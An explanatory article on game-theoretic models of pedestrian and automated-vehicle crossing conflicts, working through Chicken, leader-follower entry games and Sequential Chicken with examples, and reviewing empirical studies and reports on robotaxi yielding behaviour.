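# Game-theoretic models of pedestrians and automated vehicles, and why continuous actions make them hard to solve

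## Who goes first: the crossing conflict as a game

When a pedestrian and an automated vehicle (a vehicle that chooses its own speed and path) reach the same piece of road at about the same time, one of them has to go first. Where no traffic light sets the order, as at an unsignalised crossing, in a car park or on a street that people cross wherever they like, the best move for each depends on what the other is about to do. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such decisions. Researchers use it to predict whether a pedestrian will cross and to choose the vehicle's speed.

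Most of the models let each side choose from only two or three speeds, although a real car can accelerate, brake and steer by any amount within its limits. They are simplified this way because games with a few moves are easy to solve, while games with continuous speed and steering may have many solutions, or none that a computer can find in time to use. The smallest model, with two speeds and a single decision, already contains most of the ideas and some of the difficulties.

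### When there is a conflict at all

A *space-sharing conflict* is a situation in which two or more road users evidently intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future, a definition adopted in *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023). Their behaviour counts as interactive if they would have behaved differently without the conflict. The conflict point is where the two paths cross, and to yield is to slow down so that the other road user passes it first.

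Suppose a pedestrian is 5 metres from the edge of a car's lane and walks at 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary adult pace. She reaches the lane in about 3.6 seconds and needs another 2.5 to clear it. A car 40 metres away at 10 metres per second arrives after 4 seconds, so if neither changes speed, it reaches her path while she is still in the lane. If the car is 100 metres away, she is across well before it arrives and there is no conflict. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, built a test of this sort into the controller of a small self-driving vehicle. The controller compares the two arrival times at full speed and starts a game only if the gap is too short for one party to get completely past before the other arrives.

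### Chicken, in seconds

The standard model of the conflict is Chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Here the players are the pedestrian and the vehicle, and each has two actions, fast (carry on) and slow (yield). The set of actions available to a player at one moment is called that player's action space. Each combination of actions gives each player a payoff, which is a number for how good the outcome is for that player.

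Soni and Fox measure payoffs in seconds, so they don't have to value a collision in money or pain. U_crash is the number of seconds of delay a person would accept to avoid a collision. Suppose, for example, that whoever goes first loses no time, whoever yields loses 2 seconds, and a crash is as bad as 100 seconds of delay. If both slow down, each loses 3 seconds while they sort out who moves. In the table, the pedestrian's payoff comes first in each cell.

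| | Vehicle fast | Vehicle slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian fast | −100, −100 | 0, −2 |
| Pedestrian slow | −2, 0 | −3, −3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. The cell where the vehicle goes fast and the pedestrian slows down is an equilibrium, because the pedestrian would get −100 instead of −2 by switching, and the vehicle would get −3 instead of 0. By symmetry, so is the cell where the pedestrian goes fast and the vehicle slows down. The other two cells are not equilibria. If both slow down, either could gain by going fast (0 instead of −3), and if both go fast, either could gain by slowing down (−2 instead of −100).

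Those two equilibria are *pure*, meaning that each player takes one action for certain. There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Say the vehicle goes fast with probability p. Then the pedestrian can expect:

- from going fast, −100p + 0(1 − p) = −100p
- from going slow, −2p − 3(1 − p) = p − 3

If one of these were larger, the pedestrian would always take that action, so she has reason to randomise only when they are equal. Setting −100p = p − 3 gives p = 3/101, or about 3%. The payoffs are symmetric, so the pedestrian's probability is also about 3%.

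Both players go fast with probability (3/101)², about 0.09%, or once in roughly 1,130 encounters. In about 5.8% of encounters exactly one goes fast and the other yields, and in the other 94% both slow down. Each player loses 2.97 seconds on average, which is worse than the 2 seconds lost by the player who yields in a pure equilibrium. Nearly all of the average loss comes from encounters where both slow down, and crashes contribute less than a tenth of a second.

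One crash in 1,130 encounters would be intolerable on a real street, but that rate assumes that being run over is only as bad as losing 100 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people in real traffic would put the figure at something like millions of seconds. At one million, the same formula gives each player a 3-in-a-million chance of going fast, so in the mixed equilibrium both players almost always wait for each other.

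### What the players have to know

The vehicle's 3% probability of going fast comes from the pedestrian's payoffs, not its own, because it is the probability that leaves her indifferent between her two actions. If only the pedestrian's crash penalty rises to 1,000 seconds, which seems fair because she has no vehicle protecting her, the vehicle's probability of going fast drops to 3/1001 while hers stays at 3/101. Oddly, the pedestrian now goes fast about ten times as often as the vehicle, even though she has more to lose.

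That solution is correct but describes most streets poorly. Adam Millard-Ball, who applied Chicken to crosswalks, observes in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians today invariably yield to cars, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose. This matches the pure equilibrium in which the vehicle goes and the pedestrian waits. But the definition of a Nash equilibrium gives no rule for choosing among the three equilibria. If a pedestrian expects the car to yield and the car's software predicts that the pedestrian will yield, they can collide even though neither prediction involved a reasoning error.

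Even after an equilibrium has been chosen, the theory rests on strong assumptions about both players. In basic game theory both players know the payoffs in advance, as Camara and Fox (2022) note in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*. But a vehicle approaching a stranger cannot tell whether she is late for a train. Soni and Fox acknowledge that pedestrians and drivers are in practice uncertain about each other's payoffs, and leave modelling that uncertainty to future work. The theory also assumes that each player finds the best reply without error and trusts the other to do the same. At a mixed-strategy equilibrium, each player is indifferent between the actions, so neither has a reason to keep to a probability of 3% rather than 2% or 10%. Some models relax these assumptions by letting players err (quantal response) or reason only a few steps ahead (level-k).

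### The vehicle that always yields

Now suppose the vehicle's software stops for anyone in its path, and pedestrians know it. The pedestrian's best reply is to go, for a payoff of 0 rather than −3, and the vehicle loses 2 seconds. One such delay is negligible, but the next pedestrian faces the same payoffs, and on a busy street a steady stream of them can keep the vehicle from moving. This is what people who work on automated vehicles usually mean by the *freezing robot problem*. Each encounter ends in a Nash equilibrium of Chicken, the worse of the two pure equilibria for the vehicle's passengers.

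It is less certain how far pedestrians would exploit this. Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire, a video analysis and a modelling study by Millard-Ball, which all suggest that people may take advantage of a vehicle once they understand that it always yields. That would be bad for a taxi operator but might be good for pedestrians. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball thinks automated vehicles may encourage a shift towards neighbourhoods built around walking, though being slow in town may hold back their adoption.

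The term originally described a different mechanism, in which a robot can get stuck in a crowd without anyone exploiting it. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described how, past a certain level of complexity, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that sharper forecasts of individuals would not prevent this, even though the region each person might occupy spreads with time until the regions cover the floor. People get through a dense crowd by making room for each other, and a forecast that treats their motion as independent of the robot's leaves out the gap that would have opened.

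Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Their robot had to travel 6 metres through the crowd, and they collected 488 runs over about three months. At densities near one person per square metre, a planner that modelled mutual avoidance did about as well as a human operator steering by remote control. A planner that didn't model it behaved unsafely more than three times as often. The researchers admit that an operator walked within a few metres of the robot on every run and probably affected the crowd, though they tried to keep conditions the same for every method. The result is good evidence that a planner performs worse when it ignores how people respond to it, but weaker evidence about roads, where one party is a two-tonne vehicle.

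Driverless taxis now give some idea of what companies do about the problem. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (Deng et al., 2026), which draws on interviews with riders in China, lists slow speed from over-caution among their complaints. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, which operates in several American cities, has moved away from always giving way. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" (Bindley, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025). He said that the change was necessary for expanding in San Francisco and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. One man told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front in a crosswalk. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes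 the same behavior, with cars starting to roll when the pedestrian has nearly cleared the road.

Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed more than a dozen Waymos failing to yield to him at one marked crosswalk within a week, according to Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*. In one video he takes a single step off the kerb and waits. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* reports Waymo's response that its cars look for "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion. In the game's terms, Fowler stepped out, then played slow, and the car went. He objects that California law requires the car to stop regardless. A payoff table in seconds leaves out this legal requirement unless the modeller adds it.

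None of this shows that Waymo's software solves a game, and a few anecdotes can't show how often pedestrians exploit it. It also isn't clear that assertiveness has made the cars dangerous overall. Electrek's *Waymo says its robotaxis are up to 25x safer for pedestrians* (2025) gives company figures of 82% to 92% fewer collisions with pedestrians and cyclists than the average driver over 56.7 million miles, though those miles largely predate the reports of bolder driving. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. In January 2026 an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old who was crossing midblock in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary page, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*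 (2026). Models that assume both players weigh outcomes to the second are a poor fit for a child that young.

As a remedy, Camara and Fox propose a vehicle that mostly yields but sometimes, unpredictably, doesn't. The small chance of a bad outcome is then a *credible threat*, one that the other player has reason to believe, so some pedestrians will wait. They add that the threat could be something milder than injury, such as the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close.

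### One decision or a series of them

The worked example is a one-shot game, in which each player decides only once. Real crossings take several seconds, during which both parties watch each other and adjust. A dynamic game models this as a series of moves. The state is the list of quantities that describe the situation at one moment, here mainly positions and speeds. Each pair of moves changes the state, and the players make their next moves from the new state.

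The table above assumed a payoff of −3 for mutual hesitation. In a dynamic game, that payoff has to be calculated. If both players slow down, they end up a little closer to the conflict point and still have to settle who goes first, so their payoffs are what they can expect from the game that starts there. The modeller has to solve that later game to fill in the earlier table. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) built Sequential Chicken this way in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, with two speeds to choose from each turn.

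The order of moves also matters. In the table, neither player sees the other's choice before making their own, so the moves are simultaneous. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first and the other, the follower, responds. If the vehicle leads and commits to fast, the pedestrian compares −2 for waiting with −100 for going, and waits. If it commits to slow, she goes. The vehicle knows both replies, so it picks fast and gets 0. This method of working from the last decision back to the first is called backward induction. Michieli and Badia (2018) used it in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* to model a pedestrian deciding whether to jaywalk in front of an approaching car.

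Fixing the order of moves removes the mixed equilibrium and the ambiguity, and gives the leader the whole advantage. If the pedestrian leads in the same payoff table, she crosses and the vehicle waits. The modeller's choice of leader therefore nearly determines who wins. At a real crossing, it is often unclear who committed first, and a pedestrian who steps out while looking at a phone may have made an effective commitment.

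In a dynamic game, an open-loop strategy is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, such as "brake for one second, then hold speed for two". A feedback strategy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "brake if the pedestrian is within a metre of the kerb and still walking". In an open-loop equilibrium, each player chooses the best sequence while treating the other's as fixed, so the vehicle gains nothing by edging forward to see whether the pedestrian hesitates. With feedback strategies it can gain, because edging forward changes the state and the pedestrian's action depends on the state. Feedback strategies are closer to what people do, but they are much harder to compute because a rule has to cover every situation that could arise.

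### Predicting the pedestrian and planning the drive

A solved game gives a strategy for each player. Researchers use the pedestrian's strategy as a prediction. They can compare the predicted chance of yielding with what people do, and adjust the crash penalty until the two agree. They use the vehicle's strategy as a plan, which has to be safe and reasonably quick even when the pedestrian departs from the equilibrium. A model that predicts pedestrians well may therefore still give the vehicle a poor plan. Camara, Bellotto and colleagues (2020) reviewed the field in *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* and found that the prediction of pedestrians' paths was maturing, while *active control* was still in its infancy. In active control, the vehicle's forecast of the pedestrian takes account of its own future actions, and vice versa.

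The usual software instead forecasts where everyone will go, then plans a path around the forecast. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) points out that the vehicle's plan also affects what others do. Suppose past data suggest that 40% of pedestrians in this position walk on. With the table's payoffs, a planner that treats that 40% as fixed expects −40 from going fast and −2.6 from slowing, so it slows. It would do the same for any forecast above 3%. If pedestrians then learn that the vehicle slows, more of them walk, the next forecast is higher, and the vehicle has even more reason to yield. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, attribute excessive caution and deadlock in dense traffic to this separation of forecasting from planning.

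The forecast can also contradict the plan, and *JPPD* (2026) gives a crossing conflict as one example. If the forecast predicts that the pedestrian will wait at the kerb, but the planner brakes gently as a precaution, the braking invites the pedestrian to cross, and the forecast is out of date before the car has slowed.

The obvious fix is to forecast the pedestrian's response to each plan the vehicle might carry out. The planner then has to estimate what share of people would keep walking in front of a car that clearly isn't stopping. The vehicle loses 2 seconds if it yields, so going fast is the better choice whenever that share is below 2%. The decision can therefore depend on whether the share is 1% or 5%, and data on such a rare and dangerous event are bound to be scarce. Mustafa and colleagues warn that this approach makes the vehicle a leader and everybody else a follower, and may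 bias it towards aggression because it expects others to get out of the way. *INTERACT* (2026) similarly objects that planning first and predicting afterwards only reverses the one-way dependence between them.

Another option is to compute everyone's motion together as one optimisation. *INTERACT* objects that this assumes a shared objective, and *Driving is a Game* (2025) calls such planners overconfident. The pedestrian in the table and the vehicle's passengers don't share an objective, because each would like the other to wait. A game keeps their objectives separate and lets each side influence the other. But Mustafa and colleagues note that the computation grows quickly with the number of road users, and that real people often don't behave like the rational players the equilibrium requires.

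## One-shot and leader-follower models of a crossing

The Chicken table used made-up payoffs. A model of a real street has to derive them from something measurable, most simply distance and speed. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia build payoffs this way for an *entry game*, in which one player decides whether to enter and the other then responds. A pedestrian away from any crosswalk either crosses or stays on the pavement. If she crosses, the vehicle either keeps its speed or brakes.

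### The entry game

The pedestrian needs t_a ≈ 2.7 seconds to cross a lane 3.75 metres wide at 1.4 metres per second. A vehicle at distance d and speed v reaches her path after t_c = d/v if it keeps its speed. If it brakes at a constant rate b (Michieli and Badia use 2.5 m/s²), it arrives later, after

t_b = (v − √(v² − 2bd)) / b

If the number under the root is negative, the vehicle stops before it reaches her.

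The pedestrian's payoff from crossing is the vehicle's arrival time, t_a, minus her crossing time, t_c, so it is negative if the vehicle would hit her. Her payoff from staying out is t_a − t_b, which is positive only when the vehicle could not brake in time. The vehicle's payoff is 0 if she stays out. If she crosses, the vehicle does better to keep going when t_c is longer than t_a, and to brake otherwise.

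Backward induction gives three cases:

- If t_a < t_c, the vehicle keeps going. She is clear before it arrives, so she crosses.
- If t_c < t_a < t_b, the vehicle brakes. That delays it enough, so she crosses.
- If t_b < t_a, braking doesn't help, so she stays out.

When a vehicle approaches at 30 km/h, a pedestrian who moves first crosses without affecting it if it is more than about 22 metres away, makes it brake if it is between 13 and 22 metres away, and waits if it is closer. Moving first lets her cross ahead of the vehicle whenever it can brake in time. The vehicle can't deter her by threatening to keep going, because braking is its better choice once she is in the road.

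Michieli and Badia simulated a million encounters with automated vehicles and a million with human drivers, at starting distances between 10 and 50 metres. Pedestrians crossed more often in front of the automated vehicles. But the two cases differ in two ways: the automated vehicles averaged 30 km/h and reacted instantly, while the human drivers averaged 50 km/h and took 1.5 seconds to react. The effects are easy to separate. With reaction time r, the pedestrian stays out if the vehicle is closer than v·t_a − ½b(t_a − r)², which gives:

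| Speed | Reaction time | She stays out if the vehicle is closer than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 km/h | none | 13 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.5 s | 21 m |
| 50 km/h | none | 28 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 35 m |

About two-thirds of the difference between the first and last rows comes from speed. So the comparison mostly shows that people cross more readily in front of slow vehicles, and most of the difference would disappear if an automated vehicle drove at 50 km/h.

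In a further simulation, human reaction times varied and the pedestrian assumed an average of about a second. She underestimated the driver's reaction time in about 3% of cases, and 0.036% ended in a collision. The model produces no collisions when the players have correct information, so misjudgement caused all of these.

The model is not based on data from real pedestrians, and at least one of its predictions looks wrong. If a vehicle that reacts instantly is 1.8 seconds away, the pedestrian in the entry game crosses when it is travelling at 30 km/h and waits when it is travelling at 50 km/h, because the faster vehicle is harder to stop. But Crosato and colleagues cite evidence that people judge more by distance than by arrival time. At the same arrival time, the faster vehicle is further away, and more people cross in front of it.

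Michieli and Badia also model a cyclist at a zebra crossing, this time with payoffs set by hand. The cyclist gets a payoff of 20 for riding across in front of a vehicle that stops, and −500 for getting hit while riding. The automated vehicle's payoffs make stopping its best action whatever the cyclist does, so the cyclist rides. Then they give vehicles priority and fine cyclists 15 for crossing, and in the new equilibrium the cyclist waits and the vehicle goes. The fine alone wouldn't achieve this, because it cuts the payoff for riding in front of a stopping vehicle from 20 to 5, which is still more than the original payoff of 3 for waiting there. The result depends on their also raising the payoff for waiting to 15, on the grounds that it is now the lawful thing to do. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) adds the players' expectations of each other to one-shot crossing games and examines how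 these can encourage safe behaviour.

### A game only when there is a conflict

Most of the time, people and cars on a street don't interact strategically. *Modeling Interactions of Multimodal Road Users in Shared Spaces* (Johora and Müller, 2021) simulates streets with few or no signs, signals and markings, where pedestrians and cars have equal priority. Its model has three layers, only one of which uses game theory.

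The first layer plans a route around walls and trees with a standard shortest-path search. The second moves everyone using the *social force model*, in which one force pulls a pedestrian towards her preferred velocity and others push her away from obstacles and people, fading exponentially with distance. This layer also handles reactions that need no deliberation, such as braking for someone already in front of the car. The third layer sets up a Stackelberg game when a road user has to choose between alternatives. The pedestrian can continue, decelerate or deviate (pass behind the car), and the car can continue or decelerate. The force layer then carries out the chosen actions.

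Each game has only six possible outcomes. When Johora and Müller reran one scene from a street in Hamburg without the game layer, all the cars swerved instead of stopping, and some pedestrians went back and forth. One scene is limited evidence, but it illustrates the kind of failure the game is meant to prevent.

Their basic payoffs, before any adjustment for the situation, are below, with the pedestrian's payoff first.

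| | Car continues | Car decelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian continues | −100, −100 | 2, 0 |
| Pedestrian decelerates | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Pedestrian deviates | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

As in Chicken, whoever leads passes first. Suppose the car leads. If it continues, the pedestrian's best reply is to deviate, and the car gets 2. If it decelerates, she continues and the car gets 0. So the car continues, and she passes behind it. If the pedestrian leads and continues, the car's best reply is to decelerate, and she gets 2. Either of her other actions would get her less, so she continues and the car waits.

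Michieli and Badia describe a Norwegian study by Bjørnskau in which the same advantage appears. A cyclist who moves first at a zebra crossing rides across, and the driver yields. The follower doesn't need to see the leader's move for the leader to benefit. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019), the follower picks the action with the best worst case, and the leader chooses its own action expecting this. In the table above, a pedestrian who follows would not continue, because her worst case is −100, so a leading car can go.

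Moving first matters only if both players want to pass first. Johora and Müller adjust the basic payoffs for courtesy and circumstances, such as the other party's speed and how often the driver has already given way. In the Hamburg scene, one driver's adjusted payoff is 2 for decelerating and 0 for continuing without a crash, so the car decelerates when it leads and would also do so if the pedestrian led.

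Drivers on that street did usually give way. Johora and Müller (2022), in *On Intercultural Transferability and Calibration of Heterogeneous Shared Space Motion Models*, fitted the payoffs to about two-thirds of 104 Hamburg scenarios and tested them on the rest. The model predicted 38 of 43 car decisions correctly (88%), only two more than always guessing that the car brakes. It predicted 49 of 58 pedestrian decisions correctly (84%), three fewer than always guessing that the pedestrian continues. The model comfortably beat both guesses on the scenarios used for fitting, so some of what it learned was probably specific to them.

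The model was also less accurate on a university campus in Dalian, China, where the average error in pedestrians' simulated positions was 5.6 metres, compared with 1.7 metres in Hamburg. Drivers in Dalian gave way less often, and everyone kept less distance from others. After Johora and Müller added these habits to the model, the error fell to 3.7 metres.

### Estimating what people care about

*An Interaction Game for Prediction of Road Users’ Conflict Resolution Strategies* (Ezzati Amini, 2022) also uses a Stackelberg game, but breaks each payoff into separate motives and estimates their weights from what people did. Ezzati Amini and her colleagues later published the model in *A game-theoretic approach for modelling pedestrian-vehicle conflict resolutions in uncontrolled traffic environments* (2024). Pedestrians, motorcycles, and three-wheelers can continue, decelerate, or deviate to the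 left or right, while cars can only continue or decelerate.

The safety part of the payoff uses a risk score based on how close the two are predicted to come, when, and how fast the heavier one would be moving. If the score passes a threshold, both players lose 1. The travel part penalises detours and braking. The penalty for an extra x metres is 1 − e^(−x), which is 0.63 for one metre and levels off at 1. The social part rewards courtesy, for instance towards groups of three or more pedestrians, and adds 1 for whoever gets priority. The model multiplies each term by its estimated weight, adds them up, gives every pair of actions a probability and predicts the most probable pair.

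The data came from half an hour of video at each of two sites, which showed 120 conflicts on the Hamburg street and 158 at a mid-block crossing in Surat, India. Two road users counted as in conflict if, moving in straight lines, they would have reached the point where their paths crossed within 3 seconds of each other. The weight on braking was 3.36 in Surat and 1.13 in Hamburg, which fits with drivers in Surat yielding in only about 12% of conflicts.

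Ezzati Amini reports an accuracy of about 96% for both Hamburg and Surat, but this figure also counts every pair of actions that the model correctly did not predict. A model that always picked the wrong pair would still score 75% in Hamburg, where there were eight possible pairs, and 87.5% in Surat, where there were sixteen. The model picked the right pair in 60 of 72 test cases in Hamburg (83%) and 54 of 82 in Surat (66%). The test sets were 30% of the conflicts, and each road user took a turn as leader, so the 72 cases are presumably 36 conflicts counted twice.

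Ezzati Amini suggests that automated vehicles could use the model to predict people and to make better-informed decisions. Using it for decisions looks risky because its safety term penalizes a near miss as much as a fatal collision. In the Hamburg estimates, getting priority is worth 0.88 to a driver and hard braking carries a penalty of up to 1.13, which together can outweigh the 1.42 penalty for a dangerous conflict. These payoffs may describe drivers well enough, since none of the recorded encounters ended in a collision, but they would be a bad objective for a vehicle.

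### Who moves first on real streets

Johora, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Generalizability of Motion Models for Road Users*, tried the car, the pedestrian and a randomly chosen player as leader, and found that the car worked best. Ezzati Amini compared three rules for choosing the leader by measuring how far the resulting model was from the data, so lower scores are better. In Hamburg, choosing whoever reacted first scored 827, clearly ahead of choosing whoever was closer in time to the conflict point (976) or always choosing the car (986). But in Surat, always choosing the vehicle did best, at 1,280, and choosing whoever reacted first did worst, at 1,352.

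The Hamburg result fits the idea of a Stackelberg game, but it is hard to use in a moving vehicle because who reacted first is known only afterwards. The comparison also assumes that somebody leads and doesn't include a model with simultaneous moves.

The best evidence on that question covers only vehicles. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) measured when each of two vehicles changed speed in nearly 12,000 encounters from six data sets. Where paths crossed, both vehicles changed speed within 0.4 seconds of each other in 34% to 55% of encounters, depending on the data set, and one clearly changed speed first in 34% to 53%. Once there was an order, it usually held, which favours leader-follower models for those encounters. But the vehicle that changed speed first often drew no measurable response, and without a response it isn't a leader in Stackelberg's sense. Some of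 the encounters counted as simultaneous may also be quick reactions, since about 64% of the responses the study detected came within 0.4 seconds.

So neither order of moves is right for all traffic, and there is even less evidence about pedestrians. Timing also can't show whether people play an equilibrium. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, which compares four game models, concludes that drivers and pedestrians don't follow the Nash equilibrium.

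### What a single move leaves out

In all these models "decelerate" is one action, whether the driver eases off 40 metres away or brakes hard at 10, though these mean different things to a pedestrian. In studies reviewed by Crosato and colleagues, people feel comfortable and start crossing quickly when a vehicle brakes early and lightly, but back away when it brakes harshly. A vehicle that yields by creeping towards them can be harder to interpret. Pedestrians also send signals, by stepping into the road or looking at the approaching vehicle.

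A one-shot game cannot represent this exchange, because each side moves once and the leader's move is unmistakable. On the street, a slight drop in speed might mean the car is yielding or only that the driver is being careful, and the pedestrian finds out by watching for another second or taking half a step. Sequential Chicken represents some of this by letting the players choose again at every turn. Johora and Müller leave out deliberate communication, and their simulated cars brake more sharply than real ones, although sharp braking deters pedestrians. Ezzati Amini keeps only the last action of each road user, so a pedestrian who slows down, sees the car brake and then walks on is recorded as having continued.

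## Sequential Chicken: a dynamic game with two speeds

Fox and colleagues proposed Sequential Chicken, a game that ends when one player passes the conflict point or the two collide. It is still simple enough to solve completely, and a patient reader can solve the smallest cases by hand.

### The rules

The vehicle's path and the pedestrian's path cross at a right angle. The model divides each path into squares, counted back from the conflict point, and divides time into turns of equal length. The vehicle is y squares from the conflict point and the pedestrian is x squares from it. On each turn, both choose between SLOW (move 1 square) and FAST (move 2 squares). *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) compares this to a board game in which the players choose in secret, reveal their choices together and then move. Neither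 player can steer around the other, and their positions are the only signals they give.

The players crash if a turn ends with both of them in squares 0 or 1. Two crash squares are necessary because a player going FAST could jump over a single one. Suppose only square 0 counted, and both players started 3 squares away and went FAST. They would move to square 1, then to square −1 on the far side, passing through each other without a crash.

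Neither player can stop. *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021) explains that a complete stop could last forever, and the mathematics requires a game of finite length. If both players stopped, they would be in the same state as before, so the value of that state would depend on itself. When both players move at least one square per turn, a game that starts 10 squares away ends within 10 turns.

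Payoffs are again measured in seconds of travel time, and a crash has payoff U_crash. In the basic version, both players have the same U_crash, and both know it.

### Solving the game from the end

Write v(y, x) for the value of a state, meaning the pair of payoffs that the two players can expect from there if both play optimally. The two choices of speed lead to four possible next states, so each turn is a 2×2 game whose payoffs are the values of those states:

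| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle SLOW | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| Vehicle FAST | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

v(y, x) is what each player expects at the Nash equilibrium of this table. The definition is recursive, but the next states are always closer to the conflict point, so backward induction works: the solver starts with the states where the game is over and works outwards.

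Strictly, the value also depends on how much time has passed, but Fox and his co-authors drop this as a mild approximation, so only the two positions matter. Soni and Fox compute the whole set of solutions when their vehicle starts up, which takes several seconds. The controller then looks up the current state and randomly chooses FAST or SLOW using the probabilities in the solution. It keeps no history, so it treats a pedestrian who has already hesitated twice the same as one who has just arrived at that distance.

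### A worked example from equal distances

The interesting states are those where the players are equally far away. If one player is even a square closer, that player does best to go FAST whatever the other does, and the other has to pass second. If the players are 2 squares and 1 square away, for example, the closer one goes FAST and is past before the other arrives.

The worked example below applies the published recursion to ties, but its numbers are not from the papers. It takes the limit in which delay is negligible compared with a crash, so each player minimises only the probability of crashing. C(n) is that probability when both players are n squares away.

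**From 2 squares.** SLOW leads to square 1 and FAST to square 0. Both are crash squares, so C(2) = 1.

Suppose the players are tied at 3 squares. If both go SLOW, they are tied at 2 and will certainly crash. If both go FAST, they reach square 1 and crash. If they choose differently, one gets ahead and there is no crash. If the other player goes SLOW with probability s, the probability of a crash is s for a player who goes SLOW and 1 − s for a player who goes FAST. The two are equal in the mixed equilibrium, so s = 1/2 and C(3) = 1/2.

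**From 4 squares**, two SLOWs lead to a tie at 3, where the crash probability is 1/2, and two FASTs lead to a tie at 2, where a crash is certain. Setting s × 1/2 = (1 − s) × 1 gives s = 2/3 and C(4) = 1/3.

The same step works at any distance. Setting s·C(n−1) = (1 − s)·C(n−2) and solving for the crash probability gives

1/C(n) = 1/C(n−1) + 1/C(n−2)

so each denominator is the sum of the two before it. These are the Fibonacci numbers.

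| Squares away | Probability of SLOW | Probability of a crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | no effect | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 5/8 | 1/8 |

Each extra square cuts the collision risk by roughly 38%, because it gives the players another chance to choose differently. The risk is 1 in 6,765 from 20 squares away.

Two-thirds of the crashes from 4 squares begin with both players yielding. This happens with probability 4/9, and the probability of a crash is then 1/2, so it contributes 2/9 to the total crash probability of 1/3. Camara, Romano and their co-authors make the same point about real streets, where two polite road users can be almost as dangerous as two dominant ones. They keep giving way to each other and get closer to a collision without settling who goes first.

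### Putting delay back

Without a penalty for delay, players choose SLOW about 60% of the time even when they are far away. This is unrealistic, because people don't slow down to avoid a crash when they still have twenty more chances to avoid it. Adding a penalty for delay changes behaviour at long distances but has almost no effect at short ones.

A SLOW turn covers one square, which takes half a turn when going FAST, so it delays the player by half a turn. Suppose a crash is as bad as losing 100 turns, and let L(n) be each player's expected loss from a tie at n squares, compared with going FAST all the way.

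- A player who goes SLOW loses ½ + L(n−1) if the other also goes SLOW, and d if the other goes FAST, where d is the delay from letting the other pass.
- A player who goes FAST loses nothing if the other goes SLOW, and L(n−2) if the other also goes FAST.

Making the two options equal gives the probability of SLOW:

s = (L(n−2) − d) / (½ + L(n−1) + L(n−2) − d)

The delay d is half a turn from an odd distance and a full turn from an even one, because of the crash squares. Soni and Fox say that once one player has yielded alone, the other passes first and both go FAST for the rest of the encounter. This works from an odd distance, but from an even one the player behind has to go SLOW once more to avoid a crash. For example, if one player yields from a tie at 4, the players are at 3 and 2, and if both then went FAST they would land on 1 and 0 and crash. In both cases the outcome is certain as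 soon as one player gets ahead.

Working outwards from L(1) = L(2) = 100 gives, for a selection of odd distances:

| Squares away | Probability of SLOW | Probability of a crash from here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 27% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 7 | 59% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |

At 19 squares, carrying on is nearly safe because the players have many turns left to settle who goes first. A player who yields loses half a turn immediately and gives up first place for good, so each mostly waits for the other to yield. At 7 squares, half a turn is a small loss compared with a substantial chance of losing 100. Soni and Fox describe the probability of yielding as rising gradually towards 1/2. In this example it rises slightly above 1/2 and then falls back.

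Delay also keeps the crash risk from falling toward zero. If delay didn't matter, the probability of a crash from 19 squares would be 1 in 4,181 (about 0.02%). With delay counted, the probability is nine times higher, and starting further apart barely lowers it, since the players use the extra distance to save time. The minimum risk depends on U_crash. From far enough away, each player loses at most about one turn on average, so if a crash were as bad as losing a million turns, at most about one encounter in a million could end in a crash.

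### Which equilibrium

All of these numbers are for the mixed equilibrium. But each tie is a game of Chicken, so it also has two pure equilibria, in which the players never crash. So from 3 squares, the probability of a crash is 1/2 if the players follow the mixed equilibrium and zero if they follow a pure one.

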